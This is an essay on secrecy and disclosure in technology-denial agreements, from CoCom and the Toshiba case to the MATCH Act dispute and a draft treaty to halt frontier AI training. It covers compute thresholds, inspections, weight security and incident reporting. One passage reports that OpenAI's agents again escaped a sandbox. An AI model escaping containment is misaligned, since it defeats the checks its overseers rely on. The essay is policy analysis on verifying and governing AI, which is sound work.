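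Keeping the breach quiet mattered more. About 16 months passed between the letter to CoCom and the newspaper story. The governments may have spent some of that time gathering evidence, but Japan's trade ban came less than four weeks after the story appeared. Publicity also produced most of the penalty. Counting all $28.1 million that Toshiba Machine earned as its gain, a $100 million trade ban would deter the sale if the chance of detection were above about 28 percent. The actual threshold would be lower, because the company's profit was smaller than its revenue. A $15,000 fine would deter almost nobody, even if detection were certain.

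In 1981 the managers had little reason to expect a penalty as large as $100 million. CoCom's members had settled earlier cases in private, and Japan's trade ministry had let the floating dock through. Short limitation periods in some countries also helped violators, because breaches could go unreported for years. The first tip about the propeller machines came about two years after the shipyard had installed two of them.

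### Competitors as watchdogs

German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment in 1979 that their companies unofficially watched for firms in other countries that evaded CoCom's rules. French officials called commercial rivalry a more effective deterrent than CoCom. Neither claim assumed that companies cared about security, since a firm that has lost an order to a cheating competitor has a good reason to complain, and companies generally did not want to help the Soviets become competitors in their own market.

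A competitor is well placed to notice a breach, because it knows the customers and can recognise the machines. To be sure that a sale is a breach, though, it has to know what the rule forbids and whether the seller had permission. Firms could learn what was forbidden from published national lists, but CoCom kept its exceptions confidential. An American toolmaker that heard of a French press in a Soviet factory could not tell whether the French had broken the rules or obtained an exception. This may be one reason why American executives complained so much with so little proof.

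The Dutch controls on chipmaking tools leave competitors in much the same position. Nikon can look up which ASML machines need a licence, but if it learns that a Chinese factory has one of those machines, it has no reliable way to find out whether the ministry approved the sale.

The Toshiba case gives little reason to rely on competitors to report breaches, even though the rule was clear. Neither account of how the breach was discovered credits a competitor. If Kongsberg was making similar deals with toolmakers in four other countries, some of the firms best able to report them were taking part. Publishing the exceptions would give honest competitors better evidence, but it wouldn't help where the whole industry is cheating.

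### Enforcing a secret treaty

A binding agreement, even a secret one, gives governments more ways to punish a breach than a non-binding one. The law lecturer Azaria argues in *Secret Treaties in International Law and the Faith of States* (2018) that secrecy does not affect a treaty's legal force. In a 1994 case between Qatar and Bahrain, the International Court of Justice held that failing to register an agreement with the UN has no effect on its validity. A government can't invoke an unregistered treaty before that court, but it can take the dispute to a tribunal outside the UN system, at the risk of making the treaty public.

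A government that has suffered a breach can also act alone by taking countermeasures, which means suspending one of its own obligations towards the offender until the offender complies. It must call on the offender to stop and must notify it of the countermeasure. Azaria points out that the government can do both without publishing the broken treaty or the suspended obligation.

The obvious response to a breach, no longer keeping the same promise, works less well for technology denial than for most subjects. If one member sold the rival a forbidden machine and the others retaliated by selling machines too, the rival would gain twice. The others would have to suspend something unrelated, such as a trade concession. If that concession is in a public treaty while the denial terms are secret, outsiders will see only a government breaking its word for no stated reason.

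Azaria's argument covers treaties, so it is of little use to members of an informal arrangement such as CoCom or, probably, the 2023 understanding. Raanan suggests that a member might still have been unable to disown CoCom because of estoppel, a legal principle that can stop a party from going back on a position others have relied on. But he accepts that governments owe no reparations for breaking a non-binding agreement. In practice, CoCom's members had to rely on pressure, such as delaying a licence the offender wanted.

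### When exposure makes things worse

The Toshiba case makes exposure look like the answer, since publicity raised the penalty and turned up other offenders. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, published two years before their book on the disclosure dilemma, argue that it can also spread the offence. They describe two ways this happens:

- **Pessimism.** Governments that learn how often others break a rule conclude that few people value it and that breaking it would cost them little reputation.
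- **Threat.** Governments that learn of a breach that endangers them break the rule themselves in self-defence.

One model has three governments: an enforcer with good intelligence, a violator, and an onlooker that has so far obeyed the rule. If the enforcer can make the violator stop, it should publicise the breach, because the onlooker will see the rule working. If it can't, it should still publicise the breach if the onlooker would obey anyway, and hide it only if the onlooker would copy the violator.

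Carnegie and Carson tested this on 13 secret nuclear programmes, using declassified American documents. The United States hid what it knew about five of them (Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and Iraq before 1990) and publicised the other eight, as the model predicts. In 1969 Henry Kissinger, then the national security adviser, wrote of Israel's weapons that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". American officials feared that Arab states would seek a Soviet nuclear guarantee or, eventually, their own bombs.

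The documents are good evidence that American officials believed publicity would spread nuclear weapons and acted on that belief, but much weaker evidence that the officials were right, because nobody knows what Egypt would have done after an American announcement.

The argument applies to export controls, with some changes. A French ministry that learned Japan had sold propeller machines to Moscow might well ask why French firms should keep losing orders to Japanese firms, though it would not sell such machines in self-defence. Refusing to sell also achieves less once the buyer has the machine. News of one breach can therefore raise every other supplier's gain from breaking the agreement, and Washington approved the Cyril Bath sale for roughly this reason.

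The pessimistic outcome did not occur in 1987. The press and the investigations revealed that many allies enforced their laws badly, and Japan and Norway responded by tightening theirs. This fits the model fairly well, because Washington had leverage over the violators. Toshiba Corporation sold billions of dollars' worth of goods a year in the United States, and Japan wanted to protect that trade. Washington had much less leverage over France in 1976, so the model would imply that keeping quiet was better if other members were likely to follow the French example.

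Hiding breaches also has a drawback in the model, because onlookers who know that the enforcer sometimes conceals violations can't take its silence as a sign that everyone is complying. Carnegie and Carson suggest that a monitor with less discretion, such as an international organisation, may reduce this problem, but CoCom had no such monitor. By 1979 many American executives already believed that European and Japanese firms were flouting the rules with their governments' help. Washington's discretion had not preserved their confidence in CoCom, and it left them no way to find out whether they were right.

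## Whether secret terms build or weaken trust among allies

American executives had little faith in CoCom because they could not see what other members were doing. Governments inside an agreement can distrust each other for the same reason. Secrecy can build trust when members hide the terms only from the public, because a government that tells its partners something embarrassing learns whether they will keep it secret. Members that also hide things from other members risk losing their trust when the others find out.

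### Protecting a partner

In 2023 Washington would have liked a signing ceremony but gave it up because the Dutch and Japanese wanted no announcement, and CSIS credited it with protecting its partners. A government that has kept one agreement confidential can more easily ask for another concession, since its partner has less reason to fear embarrassment at home.

There is little evidence that the secrecy worked. An American official acknowledged the deal within days, and both allies still wrote their rules. That October, Washington extended its own controls to older ASML machines that the Dutch order had left out. Outsiders can't tell whether Washington broke a promise or acted within the undisclosed terms.

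### The lunch in London

In late March 1954 American, British and French delegations met in London to discuss shortening CoCom's lists. Over lunch on the first day, Harold Stassen, who ran the American foreign aid agency, tried to dissuade the British trade minister, Peter Thorneycroft, from proposing a very short embargo list. Stassen instead accepted a "peel-off" procedure, under which members would free each item for sale as soon as they agreed to drop it, without waiting for the end of the review. This mattered to Britain because its firms had Soviet orders waiting.

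Neither man told the French. Stassen's officials misunderstood what he had agreed to and kept treating the question as open. They and the French told the British they preferred to free the goods "en masse" after the review. CoCom's parent body, the Consultative Group, then adopted that approach by a large majority and allowed early deletions only as rare exceptions.

When Britain asked for peel-off anyway, Stassen insisted on keeping his word. In *The Acting Secretary of State to the Embassy in France*, Smith (1954) instructed the embassy on 27 April to tell the French about the lunch immediately. He hoped they would understand that Washington had never knowingly pursued two policies at once. He also trusted Britain to use the procedure sparingly, so that other members would not feel that British firms were filling Moscow's orders before anyone else could compete.

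The ambassador held the message back. Dillon (1954), in *The Ambassador in France (Dillon) to the Department of State*, replied two days later that the news could "seriously prejudice" future cooperation with France. The French were already sensitive because the Americans and British had discussed the controls without them for three months the previous winter, and had told them only when newspaper reports became too detailed to deny. The invitation to London had done much to repair the damage, because the French believed they were taking part as equals. If they learned about the lunch, they would doubt every later American assurance.

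Ambassador Dillon wanted Stassen to ask Thorneycroft to reconsider. If that failed, he wanted Stassen to write Thorneycroft two letters. One would privately promise American support for a limited number of exceptional deletions, and the other would be vague enough to copy to the French minister Schumann. Dillon was proposing to protect French trust with another secret, but he saw that it might not last. If Washington backed Britain on every item, all the members would soon realise the two had an understanding.

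The two telegrams do not make clear whether anyone ever told the French. But the episode is good evidence that a secret can build and endanger trust at the same time. Stassen kept a promise that his own delegation had not understood, which presumably raised his standing with Thorneycroft. The same promise made Washington look two-faced to France, which had supported the official American position in good faith. Publishing CoCom's lists would not have helped, because the dispute was about procedure. Stassen could have avoided most of the trouble by telling the French that afternoon.

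### What the members suspected in 1979

The Office of Technology Assessment interviewed officials and businessmen for *Multilateral Export Control Policy* and heard many suspicions about why exports were held up, some of them about American delays. CoCom's members were supposed to decide on an exception request within 18 days. If they didn't, they got two more weeks, and then the requesting government could grant extensions a week at a time. The United States broke these rules more than any other member, and some foreign governments and businessmen thought it was stalling their sales to help American competitors.

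Bureaucracy is a more likely explanation for the American delays than sabotage. The GAO examined 76 requests from 1977 and found that the United States reserved its opinion on more of them than other members did, and for longer. Its delegates in Paris often could not explain why, and some American export control officials did not know that the deadlines existed. American exporters faced delays too, since the need for CoCom's approval added an average of 40 days to most of their cases. But a French company that had waited months without an explanation could not tell whether the cause was incompetence or sabotage. By 1979 Europeans were increasingly willing to blame the procedure, so the suspicion of sabotage was fading.

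French officials had a more cynical theory, that a member would object to another's sale of an advanced product only until it could make the product itself. This does not fit the refusals of 1977 very well, because the United States objected in nearly all of those cases and was usually ahead in the technology.

Allies also resented the number of exceptions Washington sought for its own firms while it lectured them about vigilance. American exports made up about half of the exceptions that CoCom approved in the 1970s. Between 1974 and 1977 the United States submitted 2,241 of the 5,322 requests, or 42 percent, and CoCom refused none of them. All 101 refusals in those years went to other members. (CoCom presumably refused the Cyril Bath presses later.)

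The United States did most of the refusing but never had a request refused, so it is easy to see why others called this hypocrisy, although there are innocent explanations. Computers were among the most common items on the embargo list, and American companies were often the preferred or only suppliers. The American government also reviewed its own exporters' cases before sending them to Paris, so it may have stopped the weak ones at home.

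Two disputed sales show how hard it was to settle such arguments:

- **The TASS computer.** In July 1978 President Carter refused the American company Sperry-Univac a licence to sell a computer to TASS, the Soviet news agency. He reversed the decision in April 1979. Critics accused Washington of holding up the licence until foreign competitors had given up. If that was the plan, it failed, because a French firm won the contract.
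- **The Kaliningrad power station.** In 1973 the West German company Kraftwerk Union settled the economic terms for building a nuclear plant in the Soviet Union. The United States and Britain objected in CoCom in January 1975, because the Soviets had not accepted international inspections. Bonn dropped the project in March 1976 and blamed a disagreement over electricity for West Berlin. Many people suspected that American objections were the real reason, and that Washington was protecting Westinghouse, which competed with the German firm for reactor sales.

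Confidentiality probably did harm in the Kaliningrad case. The demand for inspections was reasonable, and Washington could have defended it in public. But the terms stayed confidential, and German officials and businessmen later disagreed even about whether CoCom had approved the project. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the accusations might be entirely unfounded, but noted that American behaviour had made them possible.

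More openness among the members also had a drawback. Some Europeans called the exceptions procedure a forum for commercial espionage, because rival suppliers could learn from each request what a Communist buyer wanted. The French would have preferred to stop discussing individual sales and agree only on general guidelines, leaving each government to judge sales for itself. Wassenaar's members later adopted something close to this, and the lack of a common policy on sales is now one of the arrangement's main weaknesses.

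### A public demand: the MATCH Act

Washington can also put its demands to allies in a public law. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in April 2026, would do this for chipmaking tools. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, sets out the mechanism as its Senate sponsors describe it:

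1. Allies such as the Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to match American restrictions on selling advanced chipmaking tools to China and servicing them there.
2. If they did not, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' equipment itself.

Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026) describes the 150 days slightly differently, as the time Washington would have to assess whether allied controls were comparable. Under either description, an ally that does nothing loses control of the decision.

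The bill would cover more of ASML's older lithography machines than existing rules do and tighten the rules on servicing machines already in China. China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025. Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron in Japan could also lose business.

#### The Dutch and European response

The Dutch government objected mainly to the bill's reach beyond American borders. On 26 November Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told parliament, "We will not simply be told what to do." He added that the Dutch would ask the American administration not to enforce the act if Congress passed it (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). His immediate aim was to get the act out of the annual defence bill, because he thought its inclusion made it much more likely to pass soon. The next day ten Dutch MPs submitted a motion urging the government to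 press the European Commission to publicly reject the extraterritorial provisions.

At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch against the US MATCH Act, Xinhua reported, citing POLITICO. Germany had its own reasons, since ASML's suppliers Zeiss and Trumpf are German. Several ministers raised the bill with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. Sefcovic, the EU trade commissioner, denied that Europe's export controls had gaps and offered closer coordination "on an equal footing". The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) reported that Brussels was also preparing for a possible trade confrontation.

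In early December the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress, arguing that Washington risked undermining the technological lead it wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the MATCH Act "extremely unwise" and announced his own appeal to Congress.

#### Where the bill stood on 9 December

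IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December that Democratic senator Ruben Gallego considered the bill too broad and thought it might slip to the next year. This was out of date within a day, because the final version of the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes the MATCH Act and two other export control bills, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The newspaper expected Congress to pass the package within days. Sjoerdsma was due in Washington on 9 and 10 December to argue against it.

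The Business Times attributes the bill's progress so far to anger in both parties at Nvidia, after a hearing at which lawmakers asked its chief executive, Jensen Huang, whether he had knowingly helped chips reach China. That anger had little to do with anything the Dutch had done. An ally that relies on a public bargain with Congress is therefore exposed to disputes in Congress that don't involve it.

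#### What publicity changed

The bill has one advantage for the allies over private pressure because its demand and deadline are public. The Dutch had months to organise against them and could recruit five other EU governments. In the talks of 2022 and early 2023, Dutch ministers would not describe the other governments' positions, so they would have found it hard to ask Europe for help.

Publicity also let China watch the allies quarrel. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, stated his opposition to extraterritorial measures while in Beijing on 25 November. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online, presented the dispute as proof that Washington was alienating its allies.

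The secrecy of the 2023 understanding now makes it harder for the Netherlands to defend its record to Congress. If the terms were public and the Dutch had kept to them, Sjoerdsma could show Congress what the Netherlands had promised and delivered, and point to anything Washington had promised in return. In June he cited diplomatic confidentiality when MPs asked how the bill fitted with existing agreements. Acheson had a similar problem in 1951. Because the proof was secret, he could not convince Congress that the allies were cooperating.

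The Dutch accepted much of what Washington wanted in 2023 and are fighting its demand in 2026, but the two cases differ in more than secrecy. The 2026 demand is larger and comes with a legal threat. The Dutch have also tightened their rules several times since 2023, so each further step is a greater burden.

### Does leverage decide the matter anyway?

A sceptic would say that allies cooperate when Washington can hurt them or when they fear the same enemy, and that trust and published terms make little difference. The early history of CoCom is a fairly good test of this view, because American leverage was at its greatest then and the size of the embargo list is known.

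| Year | American aid to Western Europe | Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe | Items on CoCom's embargo list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | $6.3 billion | $1.8 billion | 86 (November) |
| 1951 | $2.9 billion | $1.8 billion | 270 (November) |
| 1952 | $2.4 billion | $1.7 billion | 285 (January) |
| 1954 | $2.9 billion | $2.0 billion | 265 (March), 170 (August) |

CoCom's list tripled between 1949 and 1951 while American aid fell by more than half. If leverage from aid had decided everything, the list should have shrunk. It followed the Korean War, which began in 1950 and ended in 1953, much more closely than it followed aid. Congress only began threatening to cut off aid in 1951, so the earlier growth may not be a fair test of leverage. But that threat was still in force in August 1954, when the members cut the list by a third even though aid was still larger than the trade at stake.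 Shared fear explains these changes better than leverage does, and secrecy explains none of them, since CoCom kept its list secret throughout.

#### The Battle Act

The public threat to cut off aid was also weaker than it looked. The Battle Act let the President keep aiding a country that broke the embargo if stopping would be "clearly detrimental to the security of the United States", and no president ever cut off a country's aid. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, Washington agreed to allies' exception requests in CoCom partly because each exception gave the President grounds for continuing aid. CoCom, a confidential committee, therefore helped the government avoid carrying out its public threat.

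The government never used the Battle Act's sanction, and the Office of Technology Assessment could not tell whether this was because the threat of it worked or because officials wanted to avoid a confrontation. The Act allowed the President to spare an ally. Sjoerdsma has asked the administration to use similar discretion by not enforcing the MATCH Act, but according to its sponsors, the bill would require the Commerce Department to act.

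#### The pipe embargo

The sceptic's best case is from November 1962, when the United States tried to stop its allies from selling large steel pipe to the Soviet bloc. It wanted to delay the Friendship pipeline, which would carry Soviet oil to Eastern Europe. It took the proposal to NATO because it knew Britain would refuse in CoCom. The United States had the most influence over West Germany, which forced its companies to cancel contracts they had already signed. Washington had less influence over Britain, Italy and Japan, which could go on selling similar pipe, and Britain ignored the NATO directive.

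Leverage therefore predicts which governments obeyed. The embargo still failed, because it delayed the pipeline by only about a year and pushed the Soviets to expand their own pipe production. Many Europeans suspected that Washington was protecting American oil companies from cheap Soviet oil. They had not forgotten the episode by 1979, and the Kaliningrad dispute revived the same suspicion.

#### Cooperation without leverage

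CoCom was still working in 1979, long after the aid had ended. Officials in West Germany, France and Japan said that little would change without CoCom and that they would still restrict military technology. They expected looser controls on dual-use goods, and the members would also lose a regular way of talking to each other. This suggests that shared interest is enough to sustain controls on weapons. Trust matters more for dual-use goods, because governments disagree about the danger and each has to believe that the others are not using security as an excuse to win orders.

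Extraterritorial control was the main leverage that remained. A French company that wanted to resell equipment it had bought under an American licence had to apply to Washington as though it were an American firm. German officials complained that Washington's decisions were slow and that political considerations, such as human rights in the Soviet Union, made them unpredictable. French officials thought the system let Washington delay French sales while American companies exported through their European subsidiaries. France still complied, at least officially, because so much of its technology was American in origin.

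The same method probably worked on the Netherlands, which in 2024 took over the licensing that Washington had claimed for older ASML machines. The American rule was public from the start, and the Dutch still followed it.

So far the dispute over the MATCH Act has not reduced cooperation. The EU's new controls on chipmaking equipment took effect on 20 November 2026, six days before Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands would not take orders from Washington.

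## What an agreement restricting frontier AI should publish

The machines that Washington wants the Dutch to withhold matter mostly because they make the chips used to train frontier AI, the most capable AI systems of the day. Governments have begun to reach understandings about AI itself, but so far they have published very little of what they agreed, and in one case they published two different versions.

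### What governments and companies disclose now

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and the next day each government published its own account. China's account, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has three sentences on AI, which announce an "AI Dialogue" about risks and benefits, a next meeting in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House called the same talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Chinese account does not use the new term or define an incident.

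Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI without settling what superintelligence means, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) pointed out that by 28 November neither government had explained how this would work. Nobody outside the two governments can tell whether "involved" means approving each strike or supervising a system that chooses its own targets.

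In a deal to supply AI chips, unlike a denial agreement, a government permits exports that its rules would otherwise block. The United States made such a deal with the United Arab Emirates in May 2025. The reported terms included up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them eventually for the Abu Dhabi company G42, and matching Emirati investment in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. That October, anonymous sources disclosed the first licences (The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025)), but the number of chips remained undisclosed (PC Gamer's *The US has approved billions worth of Nvidia GPU exports*). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had predicted in May that many details of such deals would stay private and that some would be shared only with Congress and the executive branch.

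The US Commerce Department was more open in November 2025, when it announced that G42 and the Saudi company Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips if they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (quoted by the Arab Gulf States Institute). Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* estimates that this is enough to fill a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. The Middle East Institute wants the department to publish the requirements so that chipmakers and data-centre operators know what they must do. The institute favours more exports to the Gulf, but opponents of the exports have just as much reason to want the text, since they can't otherwise judge whether the conditions are strict.

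AI companies have the opposite problem, because plaintiffs in a lawsuit are using their public statements as evidence of an illegal agreement. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it the same day. Six days later four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued them in federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed class of all paying subscribers. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their argument that competitors who agree to progress more slowly give customers less for their money. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. They also accept that companies may ask Congress or the White House for rules, according to *Lawsuit claims Anthropic,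 OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Fortune, 2026).

Openness gave the companies no protection, since the plaintiffs rely on the companies' public statements. A government order would protect them much better. Amodei had seen the problem and asked the US government for a narrow waiver of antitrust law. If governments agreed on a limit and each published it as a national rule, every company could obey without making an agreement with its competitors. A company that obeyed a secret instruction would look like a member of a cartel and would be unable to explain its conduct.

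### Denying outsiders and binding members

CoCom withheld technology from a rival that was not a member. But an agreement to limit frontier AI would probably need both the United States and China as members, and each would have to know the limits to comply with them. The members could therefore hide the limits only from the public and from governments outside the agreement. Hiding them from the public would be hard because engineers would have to follow them.

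*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed published proposal, a draft treaty that would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, where Scher and colleagues work, argues that it could cause human extinction. A council, initially the United States and China, would decide by consensus, and a technical body would do the daily work. Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not yet willing to sign such a treaty, but the draft is useful here because it gives specific numbers and procedures, while most proposals give principles.

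An agreement restricting frontier AI would both bind its members and deny technology to outsiders. Members would limit their own AI training, and would normally approve sales of AI chips to each other and refuse them to everyone else. The rules for chipmaking equipment would be stricter. Even a sale between members would need the consent of both Washington and Beijing, in case the buyer builds up a chip industry and then withdraws from the agreement.

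Scher and colleagues put this licensing policy in the treaty text, whereas the Dutch never published theirs for chipmaking tools. Publishing it makes sense because access to chips is one of the main rewards for joining, and countries outside the agreement won't be attracted by a reward they can't see.

### Chips and training runs

Under the draft, anyone with more than 16 "H100-equivalents" in one place or network would have to keep them in a declared, monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips in different buildings count together if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second.

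Firms need to know every part of this definition. Publishing it shows cheats how to stay just below the threshold, for example by keeping 15 chips in each of several places, so the draft forbids owners to split up or rotate chips to avoid monitoring. Keeping the definition secret would not help, because officials would have to explain the rule to every buyer who went over 16 chips.

The members' chip registers should stay confidential. Each government would list its clusters by location, type, quantity and serial number, and update the list every 90 days. The public doesn't need the addresses, which could help thieves and saboteurs. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons had a classified agreement on site locations for similar reasons. Members could publish national totals, which would let outsiders see roughly how much computing power each country had declared.

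The limits on training use floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps that a chip performs:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, the draft forbids a training run.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer submits its code and data in advance and waits for written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector.
- Below 10²², the developer needs no permission.

A separate limit of 10²³ applies to further training of models that already exist.

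Publishing the numbers lets anyone check whether they are consistent. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that escapes monitoring, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second when working in a common low-precision number format at half their top speed. They could pass the reporting threshold of 10²² operations in just over seven days, but could hardly reach the forbidden level of 10²⁴, which would take two years.

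The counting rule also has to be public, as it does for lithography machines. The H100 does twice as many operations per second in the low-precision format as in the standard one, and the draft counts each one as a full operation. A developer who counted each low-precision operation as half could use up to 2 × 10²⁴ of them in training and believe it had complied.

These limits would soon be outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 10²³ in two years and 10²² in a little over four, at which point nobody would have to report it. The draft would also restrict the research behind this trend, but it assumes some progress would continue.

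The draft agreement lets the head of the technical body change a limit immediately when waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Developers would have to learn of the change the same day, so it could not be secret. Announcing it could reveal a discovery, a problem that export controls rarely have. One estimate credits the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold saving by itself. If somebody made a comparable discovery, the members would want to cut the limit from 10²⁴ to about 1.4 × 10²³. Every laboratory outside the agreement would then know that a large saving existed and would start looking for it.

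If governments cut the limit regularly on a published timetable, a small emergency could wait for the next cut, which would disguise it a little. If only a few developers were planning runs near the limit, governments could write to them individually and publish the new limit later. This has the usual drawback of "is informed" letters, but may be worth it for a few weeks.

### Security for model weights

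An agreement that denies AI to outsiders would need its members to guard model weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the model. The agreement should publish a general security standard, such as how many people may have access to the weights. Developers have to know what standard to meet, and publishing it would reveal little to a thief about the weaknesses in a particular company's defences.

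An inspection report on one company describes the holes in its security, and the government most able to exploit them may well be another member. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, thinks corporate security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state. Yet although the 2025 draft tells inspectors to pass on only what is pertinent, it would have the technical body send everything it receives to the United States and China unfiltered. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan. For weight security, the unfiltered rule looks like a mistake. Each government should inspect its own companies and tell the other members only whether each company passed.

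That means taking the other side's word, which usually dooms an arms control agreement. It is more tolerable here because a country whose best model is stolen is normally the first to suffer. The exception is a government that deliberately lets a friendly country outside the agreement steal a model. Members would have to rely on their intelligence agencies to catch that.

### Inspections and incidents

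Under the draft, members could demand surprise inspections up to 20 times a year, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. The findings would go to the council, with no duty to publish them. But a member that later sabotaged or attacked a forbidden project, which the draft allows as a last resort, would have to publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping.

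An agreement restricting frontier AI should publish the date, country and one-word result of each inspection. A government that wants support for sanctions, let alone an air strike, needs the public to have already seen evidence building up, and publishing these details would reveal no sources. The full report should stay with the members, because governments share intelligence only with a body that protects it. Similarly, staff of the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, may not reveal industrial secrets, but the agency publishes detailed reports.

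Inspectors could also avoid learning secrets in the first place. Scher suggests that an AI system could read all of a company's code and report only whether it breaks the rules, for instance by containing a new training algorithm. Both governments would have to trust the system, and would need some way to check that it had examined all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

Incident reports need a published definition and deadline, or companies will report different things. On the day Washington and Beijing announced their incident channel, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had again escaped a sandbox, a sealed environment for running AI safely, and that the company was pausing training for a second time. The details of such a report are sensitive because other developers need them to check their own systems, but attackers could use them against a developer that hasn't done so. Software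 companies usually fix a fault before describing it in public. The members could do the same, with a final date for publication so that a company can't hide an embarrassing failure by never finishing the repair.

### Exceptions

The draft lets the technical body approve exceptions for safety tests, self-driving cars, medicine and other uses it considers safe, including training runs above the forbidden level. Either the United States or China could veto an exception. There may be only a handful of exceptions a year, each worth a great deal to the company that gets it.

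American firms missed sales because nobody told them about CoCom's exceptions. For each exception to an AI agreement, the members should publish at least the kind of use and the approximate size of the run, so that other companies know they can ask for one. Publishing the company's name is harder because its competitors would learn what it was working on, although they would probably find out anyway when it released the model. Waiting a year to publish the name would protect most of the company's lead.

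Legislators should learn the company's name at once, along with anything the company or its government gave in return for the export approval. The Emirati deal tied chips to investment, and such deals make it hard to know whether officials approved an export because it was safe.

### Naming forbidden research

Limits on computation would not hold for long if researchers kept finding ways to use less of it, so the draft also restricts research. It names four areas:

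- Better methods for training general-purpose AI
- Methods for training across scattered sites outside monitored facilities
- Advances in making AI chips
- Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The technical body would then sort the research in these areas into work that is allowed under monitoring and work that is banned.

The four areas are broad and every AI laboratory already works on them, so publishing them reveals nothing. But if a researcher asks whether a particular idea is banned and the answer is yes, the researcher learns that experts think it would work. A published list of banned methods would therefore show anyone who wanted to break the agreement which methods to study.

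The Pentagon could safely publish the names on its list of critical technologies because a rival who read them still needed years of industrial work. An AI method may need very little such work. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100s provide, which is half of what the draft would let anyone own without monitoring. But Scher notes that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at full scale, and that testing them at that scale takes enough chips to be noticeable. A hint would therefore save a cheat much of the searching, but the cheat would still need to run a full-scale test.

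The members also have to consider that refusals reveal which ideas are likely to work. Suppose researchers submit 1,000 ideas for approval, and 50 of them would make training much cheaper. Reviewers refuse 45 of those 50 and, by mistake or caution, 5 percent of the other 950, which is about 48. A refused idea then has roughly a 49 percent chance of working, compared with 5 percent for an idea picked at random, so anyone who got hold of the refusals would know which ideas to try first.

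If the reviewers instead refused half of the 950 harmless ideas, they would refuse 520 ideas in total, and only 9 percent of those would work. The list of refusals would then be nearly useless to a cheat, but the members would have stopped 475 harmless projects.

Full secrecy is not acceptable either, because Scher expects that penalties for banned research could include prison, and the case for fair notice is strongest where a government can jail people. American law on nuclear weapons offers one way to give notice without revealing secrets. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of these weapons is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, a doctrine known as "born secret". The law can therefore identify the restricted subject without describing the specific ideas it covers. The doctrine has had one serious test, in 1979, when the government tried to stop the magazine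 *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the doctrine violates freedom of speech.

Research on bombs is also much easier to recognise than research on "better training methods", which covers most of what machine-learning researchers do. A better approach for AI is the list of approved techniques in another part of the same draft. Any training run above 10²² operations could use only methods on the list. Readers would learn almost nothing from it about which unlisted methods work best, provided that the members start with every method already published and add new ones slowly. Readers would notice if the members later removed a method.

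The list covers training runs, though, and a researcher with eight chips is not doing a large one. For small-scale research the members could combine a public ban on the broad areas with private rulings:

1. A researcher in a restricted area submits a plan to the national agency.
2. The agency answers "approved" or "not approved" and gives no reasons.
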